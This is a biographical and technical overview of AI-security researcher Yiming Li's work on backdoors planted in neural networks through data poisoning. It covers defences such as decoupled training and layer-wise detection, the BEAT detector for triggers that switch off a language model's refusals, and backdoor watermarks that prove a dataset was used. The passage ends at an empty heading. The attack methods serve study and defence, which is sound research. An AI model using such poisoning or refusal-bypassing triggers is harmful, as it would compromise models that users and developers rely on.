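# Yiming Li, AI security researcher: career, work and views on data protection

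## Career, collaborators and recognition

Yiming Li (李一鸣) is a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore who studies the security of AI systems. Most of his research concerns backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker can plant in a neural network by tampering with its training. Since 2020 he has also worked on a lawful use of backdoors, in which the owner of a dataset plants one in the data so that they can later recognise models trained on it without permission. He received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in 2023. By mid-December 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp listed 20 journal articles and 44 conference papers under his entry, *Yiming Li 0004*. dblp lists eight researchers with this name, including one at Wuhan University and one at the University of California, Riverside, so a paper by "Yiming Li" is his only if the co-authors and affiliation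 fit.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might target an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into classes such as "cat" or "airplane", by stamping the same small black-and-white patch on a small share of the training pictures and relabelling them all as airplanes. Altering some of the training data so that a model learns unwanted behaviour is called data poisoning. A classifier trained on the altered collection sorts ordinary pictures correctly but labels almost anything with the patch an airplane, so testing it on ordinary pictures will not reveal the backdoor. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, used a trigger that is much harder to spot than a patch because it changes only a few pixels, each slightly.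 On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their backdoored classifier still got about 94% of clean pictures right, and it put 97.6% of the pictures with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class. How hard a backdoor is to detect depends partly on what the investigator can see. Someone with black-box access, such as a customer of a model that runs on another company's servers, can query the model and see its outputs, but not its weights or its training data.

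### Education and posts

Li earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics with honours from Ningbo University in 2018 and a doctorate in computer science and technology, also with honours, from Tsinghua University in 2023, according to the author biography in the paper by Gao and colleagues. He did his doctoral work at Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School.

Li worked on several other subjects before backdoors. His 2019 preprints listed on dblp deal with random forests, decision trees, a more robust version of the k-means clustering method, image privacy, and defences against inputs altered to fool a classifier. His first preprint with "backdoor" in its title dates from April 2020. A survey of the young field followed in July, and a first proposal to protect datasets with backdoors came in October. Within about six months of his first paper on the subject, he had begun both of the lines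 of work he has pursued since.

Li's dissertation brought together four lines of work, which he summarised in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), a two-page paper for the doctoral consortium of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. He had designed attacks on image classifiers, including some meant to work in the physical world, where a camera may capture the trigger at an unusual position or angle. He had shown that object trackers, the programs that follow a person or a car through a video, are also vulnerable to backdoors. He was looking for constructive uses of backdoors, especially to protect datasets. He was also building BackdoorBox, an open-source Python toolbox that puts many attacks and defences into one framework, because researchers wrote their code so differently that their results were hard to compare.

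Much of this work was unfinished when he wrote the summary, and the papers came out over the next few years. The main article on protecting datasets was then under review at *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, which published it in 2023. A project that used backdoors to check whether explanation tools point to the right part of an image was still "ongoing"; the paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A paper on one attack, which Li had submitted to AAAI, was not published until 2025, in a different IEEE journal.

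After Tsinghua, Li became a research professor at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, where he worked in the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security and at HIC-ZJU, the university's innovation centre in the city. He held the title in December 2023, when the web page for *Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2023), a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, listed him among the speakers.

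Li was a research professor at Zhejiang before he became a research fellow at Nanyang. The first page of the sparse-trigger paper gives both addresses for him, but according to the acknowledgements in its June 2024 version, he did most of the work while at Zhejiang and had moved to Nanyang by then. If he went to Zhejiang only after finishing his doctorate, he held that post for at most a year and a half.

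He has stayed at Nanyang since. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a December 2025 paper on detecting backdoors, still lists him as a research fellow in its author biography. The latest evidence, from May 2026, is *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on proving that a suspect image generator derives from a protected one. It lists him in the Generative AI Lab of Nanyang's College of Computing and Data Science, along with Dacheng Tao, his fellow corresponding author. The paper doesn't give job titles, so it is unclear whether he was still a research fellow by then.

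One source, dblp, conflicts with this chronology. It dates the Tsinghua doctorate to 2013, five years before the bachelor's degree and six before the earliest publication it lists. The date is almost certainly an error for 2023. The entry was also out of date in December 2025, when it still gave Zhejiang as his affiliation.

### Co-authors

No source states who supervised Li's doctorate, but the papers strongly suggest it was Shu-Tao Xia and Yong Jiang. Xia, a full professor at the Shenzhen school with a background in coding theory, co-wrote 17 of the 19 journal and conference papers that Li published through 2022. He is usually listed last, where computer scientists tend to put the supervisor. Jiang co-wrote nine of the 19 and is mostly listed just before Xia.

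Yiming Li also had collaborators outside Tsinghua in those years. Zhifeng Li of the technology company Tencent worked with him on the survey of backdoors and on attacks in the physical world. Baoyuan Wu, now at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, co-wrote five of the 19 papers. Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign co-wrote two NeurIPS papers with Yiming Li, in 2022 and 2023, both about protecting datasets.

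The table shows how many journal and conference papers dblp lists for Li in each year, and how many of them he wrote with people from each of his three universities.

| Year of publication | All papers | With Xia (Tsinghua) | With Zhan Qin or Kui Ren (Zhejiang) | With Tianwei Zhang (Nanyang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 19 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
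| 2025 | 18 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

These counts may be off by a paper or two. For instance, a 2025 article on hiding messages in synthetic speech fits poorly with the rest of the list and could be by another Yiming Li. Publication also lags well behind the work. The backdoor survey went online in 2020 and appeared in its journal in 2024, and both of the 2025 papers with Xia had been available as preprints since 2023 or earlier. The 2025 preprints therefore give a more current picture. Of the 33, Tianwei Zhang is on 15, Qin on 13, Tao on ten and Xia on five.

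The single papers in the upper rows came before Li's moves. He co-wrote a paper with Qin and Ren on defending against backdoors that appeared at ICLR in 2022, while he was still a doctoral student in Shenzhen. He and Tianwei Zhang co-wrote a paper in the summer of 2023, before Li went to Nanyang, on an attack that corrupts a model by flipping one bit of its stored weights. So each time he moved to a place where he already had a collaborator. A natural guess is that the papers led to the jobs. Tao, by contrast, first appears as Li's co-author in February 2025, on a survey with dozens of authors, and has appeared repeatedly since. The ACL Anthology's author page *Yiming Li* lists them together again on a 2026 paper about telling whether a language model saw a given text in training.

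Yiming Li still publishes with earlier collaborators, though less often. The 13 preprints with Qin all date from after Li had left Zhejiang. Xia and Zhifeng Li both worked with Yiming Li on a 2026 journal article about defeating the copyright marks in datasets for image generators. A later version of the bibliography, dblp's *YimingLi 4*, lists the article.

Li's work with two younger collaborators spans the three universities. Junfeng Guo has been a regular co-author since 2023 and was first author of three of their joint papers at ICLR and NeurIPS, one on detecting backdoors and two on protecting datasets. Shuo Shao became a collaborator in 2024 and co-authored nine of Li's 33 preprints from 2025, most of them about establishing who owns a dataset or a model. Guo, Shao, Qin, Ren, Tianwei Zhang and Tao all co-authored the 2025 perspective paper on data protection, with Li as first author.

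### Service and awards

By mid-2024, according to his biography in the paper by Gao and colleagues, Li had been an area chair for ACM Multimedia, overseeing the reviews for a portion of the submissions, and had served on the senior programme committee of AAAI. He also reviewed for several IEEE journals, including *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, which has published about a third of his own journal articles. The biography also mentions that the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* covered his research.

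Li's best-documented award is the best paper award at PAKDD 2023, the Pacific-Asia Conference on Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining. He was the third of three authors, after Najeeb Jebreel and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, on a paper about a method for filtering poisoned examples out of training data. Besides his biography, there is evidence for the award in a short version of the paper, published at IJCAI, a large general conference on AI. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2024) mentions the award in its reference list. That mention comes from the winners themselves, but the IJCAI organisers, who had no stake in the award, published the short version in a track reserved for the best papers of sister conferences.

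Li's biographies are the only source for three honours he has received, all for people early in their careers. The biography of June 2024 lists the Rising Star Award of the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai. This is probably one of the prizes of the Yunfan Award, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and its partners set up in 2020 for young researchers and present at the conference. The link is an inference from the matching name and occasion. *NJU faculty members Long Xiaoxiao and Fu Zhaoyou receive "Rising Stars" prizes*, a Nanjing University news item about two later winners, describes the 2025 round and does not mention Li. The biography in the paper by Yang and colleagues lists the other two honours, both from 2024. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia chose him for its Rising Stars in AI, and the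 German Academic Exchange Service gave him an AInet fellowship.

Li's invitation to NeurIPS is better documented, since the organisers published the programme. He gave the first of seven invited talks at the workshop "Backdoors in Deep Learning: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly", held in New Orleans on 15 December 2023. The organisers wanted to draw attention to helpful uses of backdoors, which most research had treated purely as a threat. Li's talk, *A Blessing in Disguise*, suited that aim well, as it was about using backdoors as watermarks to protect the copyright in datasets. Two of the other six speakers, Baoyuan Wu and Bo Li, had already written papers with him.

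## Research on backdoors in neural networks

*Backdoor Learning*, a 2020 survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues, gave the young field a common vocabulary, and Yiming Li's later papers use most of it. The survey also aimed to explain how backdoors differ from two other ways of making a model fail.

The survey distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered so that an untampered model gets them wrong. The attacker must work out each alteration against the finished model, usually with many queries. A backdoor attacker interferes with training, and afterwards only has to add a known trigger to an input. The survey also attributes the two attacks to different causes. Adversarial examples exploit differences between how models and people process inputs, while backdoors exploit a network's spare capacity to learn, which lets it memorise a link between trigger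 and label in addition to its real task.

Classical data poisoning makes a model perform worse overall, which the owner can notice by testing it on their own data. A later form makes the model misclassify a few inputs the attacker chose in advance. Many backdoor attacks also work by poisoning data, but they leave performance on clean inputs intact and can affect any input with the trigger.

### The attack as a trade-off

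Li and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on an image classifier as a minimisation problem. The attacker starts from a clean training set $\mathcal{D}_t$, picks a subset $\mathcal{D}_s$ to poison, and looks for a trigger $t$ and model weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{t,\,w}\; R_s(\mathcal{D}_t-\mathcal{D}_s)+\lambda_1 R_b(\mathcal{D}_s)+\lambda_2 R_p(\mathcal{D}_s)$$

Each $R$ is an expected share of images, and the attacker wants all three to be low:

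- Standard risk, $R_s$, is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong. These are the images with $C(x) \neq y$, where $C(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$ and $y$ is the correct label.
- Backdoor risk, $R_b$, is the share of images with the trigger on which the attack fails. Here $C(x') \neq S(y)$, where $x' = G_t(x)$ is the image after the attacker has added the trigger and $S(y)$ is the label the attacker wants. In the simplest attacks $S(y)$ is the same class for every image.
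- Perceivable risk, $R_p$, is the share of poisoned images that a person or a program can spot. A detector $D(x')$ returns 1 for those and 0 for the rest.

The non-negative weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the attacker cares about the backdoor working and about it staying hidden, relative to accuracy on clean images.

BadNets, the 2017 attack that started the field, stamps a patch on some pictures and makes no effort to hide it, so $\lambda_2 = 0$. For this case the survey sets $\lambda_1$ to the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones. The sum is then just the ordinary training error on the mixed dataset, up to a constant factor. So the attacker doesn't have to solve anything, because the victim does it for them by training normally. At the other extreme, an infinite $\lambda_2$ forbids any change that the detector would notice, such as one larger than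 a fixed size. (The survey prints the inequality for this case the wrong way round.)

The formula is more a classification of attacks than a theory of them. It doesn't predict how many poisoned images an attack needs, and $R_p$ depends on the choice of detector.

### Classes of attack and defence

The survey sorts poisoning attacks mainly by their triggers and labels. A trigger can be visible or invisible, and either an added pattern or something already in the scene, such as the green paint on a car. It can be the same in every picture or vary. The attacker can relabel the poisoned pictures or leave their correct labels in place. Leaving the correct labels makes the attack harder to notice but usually less effective. Other attacks change a model's stored weights or structure instead of its training data.

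"Backdoor Learning: A Survey" compares a backdoor to a lock and the trigger to its key. An attack works only if the model contains a backdoor, the input contains a trigger, and the two match, so a defence can stop it by removing any one of these conditions.

| What the attack needs | How a defence can remove it |
|---|---|
| A backdoor in the model | Filter the training data, limit the effect of poisoned examples during training, prune or retrain the finished model, reconstruct the trigger and train the model to ignore it, or reject a suspicious model |
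| A trigger in the input | Screen inputs while the model is in use |
| A match between the two | Alter every input slightly, for example by shrinking or flipping it |

The defenses a user can try depend on what they obtained from a third party. A user who downloads a dataset still controls the training, while one with black-box access to a model controls only the inputs and how they use the outputs.

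Nearly all these defences are empirical, meaning they rest on observations about known attacks. Li and colleagues judged that later attacks had got past almost all of the empirical defences. Certified defences have a mathematical guarantee, but only under assumptions that rarely hold, and they tend to perform worse in practice than empirical ones.

Many early backdoor defences assumed that every poisoned picture carries the same trigger, and some searched for a single pattern that pushes all kinds of pictures into one class. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) describes an attack that violates this assumption by using invisible triggers that differ from picture to picture. The paper appeared at the vision conference ICCV in 2021, with Yuezun Li as first author and Yiming Li as second. An earlier attack by other researchers had also varied the trigger, but its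 triggers were visible and the attacker had to control the training process, whereas the ICCV attack only requires altering data.

The survey says this attack bypasses most existing defences, but later results only partly support that. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, which won the PAKDD award, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) tested several detectors on CIFAR-10. STRIP, which relies on fixed triggers, caught 65% to 69% of the inputs in three attacks with a fixed patch or overlay. It caught 56% in the ICCV attack and only 2% in the earlier attack with varying triggers. SCAn, which looks for statistical anomalies in the network's internal features, caught 99.9% of the inputs in the ICCV attack. So varying the trigger weakens defences that look for one pattern, but not necessarily those that examine the network's internal features.

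### Training without trusting the labels

The most developed defence among these papers, *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022), came out of an internship in Shenzhen. It is designed for a user who trains a model on a dataset from an unknown source. The attacker can change the data but not the training, and the user has no clean data for comparison.

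An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a small classifier, which turns the features into a label. Ordinary training adjusts both at once to reproduce the labels. Huang and colleagues found that, under this training, poisoned pictures form a cluster of their own in the feature space. They attribute this to the false labels, which push the network to treat a dog and a ship as the same thing when both carry the patch. The defence splits training into three stages to prevent this.

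1. The user throws away all the labels and trains the extractor with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give both copies similar features. There is now no label to connect the patch to "airplane", and the alterations damage the patch itself. A poisoned picture of a dog ends up near the other dogs.
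2. The user freezes the extractor and trains only the small classifier, this time with all the labels. A dog with the label "airplane" now looks like a plain mistake, and the classifier fits it badly. A loss function designed for mislabelled data widens the gap. The user then trusts the half of the pictures with the lowest loss. This half need not contain every clean picture, as long as it contains very few poisoned ones.
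3. The user keeps the labels of the trusted half, drops the others, and fine-tunes the whole network with MixMatch, a method that learns from labelled and unlabelled pictures together. The network can still learn from the untrusted pictures, but not from their labels.

Huang and colleagues tested the defence with a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and on part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used the attacks BadNets; Blended, which adds a faint overlay; WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture; and two strengths of the label-consistent attack, which leaves the labels correct. They poisoned 5% of the pictures, or 2.5% for the label-consistent attacks.

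| Dataset and attack | Accuracy on clean pictures, without → with defence | Attack success rate, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 94.92% → 92.41% | 100% → 0.96% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 94.14% → 92.18% | 98.25% → 1.73% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.29% → 91.20% | 98.64% → 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent (weaker) | 94.90% → 89.67% | 99.33% → 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent (stronger) | 94.82% → 91.45% | 99.19% → 0.34% |
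| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 80.23% → 80.99% | 90.49% → 0.26% |
| ImageNet subset, Blended | 82.07% → 81.63% | 95.57% → 0.16% |
| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 80.98% → 82.05% | 96.22% → 0.33% |

Attack success drops sharply, but accuracy also falls. In the paper's text, the loss in accuracy is below two points for attacks that change labels, but the results show losses of 2.5 points for BadNets and 3.1 for WaNet on CIFAR-10.

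Further experiments tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. With an extractor trained on labels in the usual way, the attack success rate went back above 98% for all four attacks. With the label-free extractor and an ordinary classifier on top, BadNets succeeded only 5% of the time, but accuracy fell to 82%. So the label-free first stage provides most of the protection against the backdoor, and the full procedure recovers about ten points of accuracy.

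### What later work found about the decoupling defence

BackdoorBench is the main attempt to compare attacks and defences on equal terms. It is separate from Li's own toolbox, BackdoorBox. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attacks against nine defences, including the decoupling defence. The 2024 version (Wu, Chen and colleagues) extended the comparison to 11,492 pairs of attacks and defences. BackdoorBench is not a fully independent check on the decoupling defence, since its lead author, Baoyuan Wu, was also a corresponding author of the decoupling paper.

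In the 2024 results, however, most attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded more often against the decoupling defence as the share of poisoned pictures rose from 0.1% to 10%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the filtering step, which misses more poisoned pictures when there are more of them. The original paper had reported that the defence still worked with 20% of the data poisoned. The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other, since the attack success rate can rise and still be low, but the share of poisoned data matters more than the original paper suggests. Most defences in the benchmark also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets.

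Attackers who know about the defence are harder to stop. Huang and colleagues tested one such attack, in which the attacker had the clean dataset and the network design. They optimised a trigger to keep poisoned pictures in a separate cluster even after label-free training. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on an undefended model and 1.0% of the time against the defence. They suggest that the trigger fitted the attacker's own copy of the extractor and stopped working when the user trained a new one from a different random start.

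That test did not cover backdoor attacks on self-supervised learning, which the paper set aside on the grounds that they required control over the training itself. CTRL, an attack that other researchers published in 2023, doesn't require that control. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) describes it as using poisoned pictures with an invisible trigger to attack SimCLR, the method in the defence's first stage. The BackdoorBench catalogue lists it as needing only altered data, with the labels left correct. The defence's second stage looks for pictures whose labels don't fit, so it probably wouldn't help much against CTRL. This is an inference from how the two methods work, not a measured failure, but the claim that label-free training purifies the extractor does not hold in general.

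Researchers now build defences, such as *DEFUSE* (2026), for self-supervised models themselves. *DEFUSE* too weakens against an informed attacker. Its detection score falls to 0.78 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) when the attacker adds small optimised changes to each input. Adding random noise to the inputs raises it to 0.90.

The decoupling defence also has practical limits. According to *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), it takes 1,000 passes through the data in the first stage, 10 in the second and 200 in the third. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) points out that it has to train the whole extractor, so users who want to start from a ready-made one, as many now do, cannot use it. The defence remains a standard point of comparison, for instance in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026).

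Later work has separated the backdoor from the main task in other ways. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a decoy branch to the network to absorb the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, attack success in the main branch fell to 0% during training while it stayed at 100% in the decoy. Separating the features alone failed in every case because the classifier adapted and still learned the backdoor, so the method also had to separate the two branches' predictions.

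### Catching triggers while a model is in use

A user who receives a finished model can't change how it was trained, but may be able to screen its inputs. Jebreel and colleagues developed a method that does this for image classifiers. It needs access to the network's internals and a small set of clean images, which was a tenth of the test set in the experiments.

A network processes a picture in layers, and previous detectors mostly looked at the last one before the final classifier. By then, a poisoned picture may look just like a real member of the target class. Jebreel and colleagues found that the difference tends to peak earlier, at a "critical layer" where clean pictures have started to move towards their class and the trigger hasn't yet taken full effect. To find it, they average the features of clean pictures in each class at each layer, and measure how closely the features of individual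 clean pictures match the direction of that average. They pick the layer where this similarity jumps most and add up the similarities there and in the two layers before it. The method flags a new picture if its total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average total for clean pictures.

Across six attacks, the method detected 98.1% of poisoned inputs on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, it detected nearly all poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. The researchers ran the attacks with BackdoorBox but re-implemented the competing defences. The best evidence for their idea is a test that changed only the layer a detector used. Against the BadNets attack on GTSRB, the older detector AC caught 0.3% of poisoned inputs with the usual layer and 96.3% with the critical ones.

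An attacker who controls training can try to evade layer-wise detection by penalising the model whenever poisoned pictures stray from the target class at any layer. Jebreel and colleagues tested this with BadNets on CIFAR-10. The detector caught 94% of poisoned inputs at a penalty weight of 0.90, 24% at 0.91 and none at 0.92. The model's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 90% to 80% and then 69%, and Jebreel and colleagues argue that a user would reject such a poor model. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10, where good accuracy is well established, but less so for a new task with no benchmark. Layer-wise detection has since become a family of methods, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also recommends for deciding which layers to repair.

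Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a backdoor can switch the refusals off whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The harmful answer then depends on the request, so defenders cannot look for a single fixed output. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), with Li as one of two corresponding authors, presents BEAT, a method for detecting the missing refusal. BEAT needs only black-box access to the model.

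BEAT uses a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. When a user sends a prompt, BEAT appends it to the probe, samples ten answers of ten words each, and compares them with stored answers to the probe alone. An ordinary prompt barely changes the answers because the model still refuses. A prompt containing the trigger changes them because the model starts to comply with the probe. BEAT blocks any prompt that shifts the answers by more than a set amount.

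Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on five backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had made. Its average detection score was 99.6%, on the same scale as the DEFUSE score. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, BEAT caught every prompt with a trigger, while three older black-box detectors caught less than 60% on average. The models tested were small or old by the standards of late 2026.

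BEAT relies on the trigger still working when it comes after the probe. The researchers tested this with triggers made of a sentence structure instead of particular words, because the added text might disrupt them. The score dropped to 93.7%, and using three probes raised it to 96.5%. Poisoning fewer training examples made little difference. Neither test covers an attacker who trains the model to ignore the trigger when another request comes first, which seems the more obvious countermeasure.

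Numbers like these may not hold up under harder tests. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about a fifth of the papers used the full ImageNet benchmark. When the reviewers re-ran a selection of defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed well below the published claims. The reviewers also found that researchers almost never test against an attacker who knows the defence. Li and his co-authors did so in all three of these papers, but they chose the attacks themselves.

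## Proving that a model was trained on a protected dataset

Many public datasets are free for research and teaching but not for commercial use, and their owners have no good way to enforce that condition. A company that trains a product on such a dataset usually publishes neither its training data nor the model's weights, so an outsider can at most submit inputs to the model and see its outputs. Encrypting the dataset would also lock out the researchers it is meant for. An ordinary copyright mark in the pictures doesn't help, because the company doesn't publish the pictures it trained on.

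Li's approach is to plant a backdoor in the dataset before releasing it, then check suspect models for that backdoor. Researchers call the backdoor a "backdoor watermark" and the check "dataset ownership verification". *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a short workshop paper, introduced the idea. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), Li's main journal article on the subject, developed it into a full method.

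### How the test works

The owner adds a trigger to a small share of the training pictures, relabels them all as one target class, and publishes them with the rest. To check a suspect model, the owner takes new pictures that don't belong to the target class and submits each one twice, with and without the trigger. If the model was trained on the marked dataset, adding the trigger should sharply raise the probability the model assigns to the target class.

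A one-sided paired t-test decides whether the rise is large enough. For each picture, the owner subtracts the target-class probability without the trigger from the probability with it, and then computes

$$t=\frac{\bar d-\tau}{s/\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of these differences, $s$ their standard deviation and $m$ the number of pictures. The margin $\tau$ is the rise that the owner wants the model to exceed. Without a margin, even a rise of 0.01 could be statistically significant if it was consistent enough. With 100 pictures, a $t$ above about 1.66 is significant at the 5% level.

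To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an owner tests 100 pictures with a margin of 0.20. The mean target-class probability is 0.05 without the trigger and 0.90 with it, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. Then $t = (0.85-0.20)/(0.20/10) = 32.5$, far above the threshold. For an independent model, the trigger might raise the mean probability only from 0.05 to 0.06. With the same standard deviation, $t = (0.01-0.20)/(0.20/10) = -9.5$, which doesn't support the owner's claim.

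The trigger doesn't have to work every time. If the target-class probability of every unmarked picture is below $\beta$, Li and colleagues show that the test succeeds when the share $W$ of marked pictures that the model puts in the target class satisfies

$$\sqrt{m-1}\,(W-\beta-\tau) > t_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{W-W^2}$$

Here $t_{1-\alpha}$ is the significance threshold. With 100 pictures, $\tau = 0.20$ and $\beta = 0.05$, $W$ only has to be about 33%. A company that wants to escape detection therefore has to remove most of the watermark.

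### What the experiments found

In the 2020 paper, Li and colleagues marked 5% of the images in CIFAR-10 and in the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, and used a strict margin of 0.5. The test detected the model trained on the marked data every time, even where the trigger worked on only 74% of images. But they reported no tests on models trained without the protected data, and a test that flagged every model would also have scored 100%.

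The later paper fills that gap. Li and colleagues marked 10% of the examples in six datasets of pictures, texts or graphs (networks of linked points). On each dataset, they tested two kinds of neural network and four triggers, using 100 examples per test and a margin of 0.2. The table gives the range of results for models trained on the marked data.

| Dataset | Rise in target-class probability | Weakest p-value | Largest loss of accuracy (points) |
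|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 0.93–0.99 | $10^{-56}$ | 1.0 |
| ImageNet subset (pictures) | 0.72–0.99 | $10^{-23}$ | 1.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.86–0.92 | $10^{-39}$ | 2.2 |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia extracts) | 0.99–1.00 | $10^{-111}$ | 0.3 |
| COLLAB (scientific collaborations) | 0.83–0.92 | $10^{-43}$ | 1.4 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K (online discussions) | 0.91–1.00 | $10^{-64}$ | 6.6 |

For innocent models the probability hardly moved, and the p-value was 1 in all 48 combinations. So the test clearly separates innocent models from those trained on the protected dataset, at least when nobody is trying to defeat it. The claim that the watermark does no harm to the dataset is less well supported. When discussing accuracy on graphs, Li and colleagues mention only the drop on COLLAB, not the much larger drop on the Reddit data.

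A 10% watermark is also a lot to ask of a dataset's owner. In CIFAR-10, it means publishing 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures with the wrong label. Li and colleagues found that 1% was often enough for the trigger to work reliably.

The evidence is weaker if the model returns only its predicted label, without probabilities. The owner then has to use a Wilcoxon test instead. This test still identified every model trained on the marked data, but the p-value rose to as much as 0.018. Li and colleagues also recommend choosing a target class near the middle of the numbering, which is odd because class numbers are arbitrary.

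They also tried to remove the watermark. After they retrained the last layers on clean data, the trigger still worked on more than 60% of pictures even in the worst case, well above the 33% in the example. Pruning the network removed the watermark only when it also ruined the network's accuracy. However, a defence that looks for poisoned examples during training found the marked pictures in both image datasets, though not the marked texts or graphs.

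A good defence against backdoors is also a good way to remove a backdoor watermark, which is a basic difficulty for Li's programme. The decoupling defence almost completely disabled BadNets and Blended, the same two attacks that the watermark uses for images. None of these papers tests the defence on the watermark, but the watermark would probably not survive.

### The backdoor left in honest users' models

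Li himself raised the first objection, which is that a watermarked dataset puts a working backdoor into every model trained on it, including those of researchers who respect the licence. Anyone who learns the trigger can exploit the backdoor. The journalist Tammy Xu, covering the method for *IEEE Spectrum* in 2023, gave the example of an attacker who teaches a self-driving system to read stop signs as speed limit signs. The blog post *AI Watermarking* (Eponymous Pickle, 2023) reproduces the passage.

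*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) tries to make the backdoor less useful to an attacker. The owner gives each marked picture a random label instead of giving them all the same one, so the trained model's predictions vary when the trigger is present. An attacker can still cause a mistake but can't choose which wrong label the model gives. The owner tests whether the trigger lowers the probability of the correct class by more than a set margin, which was 0.25 in the experiments. The p-values were $10^{-36}$ on CIFAR-10 and $10^{-10}$ on a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

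Li and colleagues also made a version that keeps the correct labels, which is harder to spot. It gave p-values of $10^{-14}$ and 0.003, and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.5% to 87.0%. Models not trained on the dataset also came closer to the margin, and on ImageNet the trigger lowered one such model's correct-class probability by 0.14. This is unsurprising, since many patterns could confuse a classifier a little, but few would push it towards one particular class.

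A year later, Li and his co-authors rejected this solution too. In *Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), they argue that no backdoor watermark can be harmless, because the owner can only recognise the model by its mistakes. They propose recognising it by its success on pictures that ordinary models mostly get wrong. They generate these pictures as strange-looking versions of the ones in the dataset, then slightly alter some of the training pictures, without changing the labels, so that a model trained on them learns to classify the strange versions correctly. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary model classified 13% of the strange pictures correctly and a watermarked one 90%.

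Guo and colleagues measure harm as the share of the owner's test pictures that the watermarked model gets wrong.

| Watermark | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Harm on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet | Harm on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.5% | 1.00 | 60.0% | 1.00 |
| Untargeted, random labels | 91.5% | 0.85 | 56.1% | 0.84 |
| Untargeted, correct labels | 86.3% | 0.89 | 51.8% | 0.81 |
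| Domain watermark | 90.9% | 0.10 | 59.1% | 0.42 |

The way the harm score is defined favours the domain watermark. A backdoor watermark works when the model gets the test pictures wrong, while a domain watermark works when the model gets them right, so the better a domain watermark works, the lower its score. The argument behind the score is still sound, because an attacker who discovers a domain watermark learns only how to get correct answers on strange pictures.

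The domain watermark gives weaker evidence on harder data. Its p-value was $10^{-54}$ on CIFAR-10 but $10^{-6}$ on Tiny ImageNet, where the watermarked model classified only 58% of the strange pictures correctly. Guo and colleagues accept this as a trade-off for harmlessness, since a model that does poorly on ordinary pictures will do poorly on strange ones too.

Other researchers have kept working on backdoor watermarks. *SSCL-BW* (2025) uses a different mark for each picture and keeps the labels correct. According to the paper, wrong labels are easy to spot, while earlier watermarks with correct labels fail on high-resolution pictures. The 2022 results support the second claim, since two earlier methods with correct labels worked on less than 3% of the ImageNet pictures that the model otherwise classified correctly.

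*X-Mark* (2026) applies a backdoor watermark to medical images and tests whether the suspect model misclassifies marked images. The harm objection seems especially serious here, because the same behaviour in a deployed model could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### Secrecy and tampering

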